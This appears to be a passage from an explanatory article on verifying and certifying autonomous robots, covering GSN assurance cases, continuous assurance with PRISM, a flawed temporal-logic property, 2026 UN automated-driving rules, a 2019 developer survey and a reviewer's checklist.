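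### An assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation

In an assurance case, engineers write down how the evidence supports the claim that a system is acceptable, so that others can look for mistakes. Many of them draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the engineers divide a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Context states the conditions in which a claim applies. A small case for the delivery robot, with invented figures, could look like this:

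- Goal 1: The robot causes harm on at most 20 in 10,000 missions.
  - Context: Parcel deliveries in daylight on listed pavements, without snow or ice.
  - Strategy: Treat missions on which the proof's assumptions hold separately from those on which one fails.
    - Goal 2: Missions on which all assumptions hold contribute at most 5 in 10,000.
      - Solutions: The braking proof, and conformance tests of the robot against the model.
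    - Goal 3: Undetected assumption failures contribute at most 6 in 10,000.
      - Solutions: Measured failure rate, fault-injection results and incident records.
    - Goal 4: The fallback contributes at most 9 in 10,000.
      - Solution: Emergency stops on every type of pavement.

A reviewer can start at the top and check at each level whether the smaller claims, if true, would be enough to support the larger one. Here their contributions add up to exactly 20, which leaves no margin. If rain cuts the detection rate to 50%, the contribution under Goal 3 rises to 30 and Goal 1 fails, even though the proof is still correct. Goal 2 is also worth checking, because its 5 in 10,000 has to cover errors in the code, mismatches between model and robot, and kinds of harm that the requirement leaves out.

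The self-assessment isn't part of this safety case. The operator could add it under Goal 3, but would need evidence that the self-assessment detects failures that the monitors miss.

Leahy and colleagues expect that engineers will have to present the same argument in several forms, because users want to understand how the system behaves without the detail developers need.

### Keeping the case up to date

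An argument written before deployment can become outdated when the robot or its surroundings change. Topcu and colleagues therefore want assurance arguments to adapt continually, in a way that everyone involved can follow. A dynamic assurance case is one that changes with data from the running system.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a pipeline for combining the evidence in one safety argument, and try part of it on a model of a nuclear inspection robot. The robot visits four waypoints and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot down if the radiation exceeds a first threshold and stops it if the radiation exceeds a second. Once stopped, the robot waits for someone to retrieve it.

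The researchers checked the design in two ways. One model checker examined the safety controller, which has 209 states in their model, and confirmed among other things that it can't deadlock. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, calculated figures such as the chance that the robot completes its round or enters a forbidden zone. Their software then builds the assurance case from the PRISM results:

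1. An engineer changes a property and saves the file.
2. The software runs PRISM and reads the results.
3. It writes a new GSN argument with one goal for each property. The formula is the goal's context and the result is its solution.
4. The engineer adds tags by hand, which can record the monitor that watches an assumption and the cost of redoing the evidence.

In the full design, when a monitor detects a broken assumption, it reopens the goal that depends on that assumption. After a software update, engineers classify the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, and decide what to redo first based on cost and importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part so far, leaving the runtime monitors and the handling of updates to future work. Engineers still have to link the first model checker's results by hand.

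The design also reopens a goal if its confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Such a threshold can be too lenient for a case with many goals. If an argument needs ten goals and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

Automation keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, but it doesn't establish that the formulas are right. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode, which they call Caution. In words close to the earlier notation, their formula is

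P≥1 [F (*warning* ∧ *caution*)]

or "with probability 1, there is some moment at which radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in Caution mode". A robot that ignores nine warnings and reacts to the tenth satisfies this formula. A perfect robot doesn't satisfy it if there is any chance of a mission without warning-level radiation. The requirement in the description needs a G, as in "whenever there is a warning, the robot is in Caution or a stricter mode at the next step".

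The paper also describes the emergency mode inconsistently. In the model, the robot halts where it is, but in its discussion of regulation the paper describes the same response as an immediate withdrawal. A halted robot stays in the radiation, so a reviewer would need to know which behaviour the operator wants.

### Who verifies a system that re-verifies itself

Leahy and colleagues would like an autonomous system to work out how far a change has weakened its original verification and, for example, warn its users. More ambitiously, they imagine a system that updates its own verification by running new simulations or tests, though they note that verifying this re-verifier would be a new challenge. Adding a second program to check the re-verifier wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to verify that program.

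Engineers can again rely on a small, fixed proof checker for the new proof, no matter which program found it. Simulations have no equivalent, because no checker can establish from a simulation alone that it resembles real streets.

Another safeguard is to limit which changes the robot may make on its own. The braking theorem holds for any positive braking value, so the ground robot can use a new measurement without a new proof. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second, its real braking is 2 metres per second squared and it needs 1.31 metres of clearance. If it wrongly lowers the braking value to 1.5, it keeps 1.68 metres away and loses some time, but if it wrongly raises the value to 2.5, it keeps only 1.09 metres away and may hit something. An operator could therefore let the robot lower the value by itself and require a person to approve any increase.

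### What standards and regulators accept

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations, and describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Standards give guidance on how to demonstrate compliance, but in 2020 most said little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty.

Leahy and colleagues describe safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, as a shift from following general rules to arguing from evidence about a particular system. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for developers to provide a safety case. In aviation, DO-333 supplements the software standard DO-178C and sets out how formal proofs can count as evidence towards certification. These proofs concern the software, so developers still need other evidence about sensors and brakes. The European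 Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more advanced automation.

The newest rules for cars also rely on safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to a session report on the site, Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

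Manufacturers need several kinds of evidence:

- Audited safety management over the system's whole life, and test environments, including virtual ones, that meet credibility criteria (UN News (2026) reports both).
- Virtual, track and road tests, with a documented safety case that the system can perform the entire driving task. These appear in the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).
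- Driving at least as good as a competent human driver's, continuous monitoring after deployment and stored data about safety, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions a requirement for formal proof. A manufacturer that has a proof would presumably include it in the safety case.

The rules belong to two international agreements with different effects. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada aren't party to it and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. These details come from The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, which also quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM gave an effective date about a month after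 the vote but named no source.

Nuclear regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States have jointly published principles for AI that cover human factors, lifecycle management and documentation, among other things. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that their pipeline fits these principles, but they do not report that a regulator has assessed it.

### What developers reported

There is little recent evidence on how many developers work this way. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners, but the answers date from April to June 2019. Many of the 110 people who continued past the opening questions skipped later ones.

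Only 24% of 41 respondents said that their system had gone through certification. If that was 10 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 40%, and this understates the uncertainty because the researchers recruited through contacts, mailing lists and conferences instead of drawing a random sample. When asked whether they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, 56% of 32 respondents said yes, 22% said no and the rest chose "not applicable". Yet 45% of respondents to an earlier question worked on systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

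Automated model analysis made up 3% of the methods that respondents used on autonomous components during development, compared with 20% for simulation-based testing and 19% for unit and integration testing. The paper presents such figures as percentages of respondents, but they appear to be shares of all answers, because the options listed in a similar question about responses to errors add up to 97% even though people could choose several. The share of respondents who used automated analysis may therefore be higher than 3%.

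The most common way to monitor systems in operation was to check whether variables stayed within their ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%). The most common response to an error was to notify a human operator.

The survey is a poor guide to driverless cars in 2026. In the sample, 40% of responses came from space projects and 9% from the car industry. Only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

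### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who has to judge a safety argument can start with these ten questions.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the requirements cover both safety and getting the job done? | A robot that never moves would pass |
| 2. Have users judged example runs against the formal specification? | The formula allows a run that they would reject |
| 3. Who measured each assumption of the proof, and where? | The braking figure comes from a brochure |
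| 4. Do the proof, the tests and the robot all use the same version of the controller? | The latest update came after the proof |
| 5. Who chose the test conditions? | Few wet days in the tests, many in service |
| 6. Does each alarm leave enough time to act? | The robot can no longer stop when the alarm sounds |
| 7. What does each fallback assume? | It relies on the assumption that has just failed |
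| 8. Has anyone compared the self-assessment with results from real trips? | All the evidence for it comes from its own simulator |
| 9. Which sensors, maps and figures do several safeguards share? | Nobody has made a list |
| 10. Does the top-level claim survive if monitors detect only half of the failures? | The figures add up with no margin |
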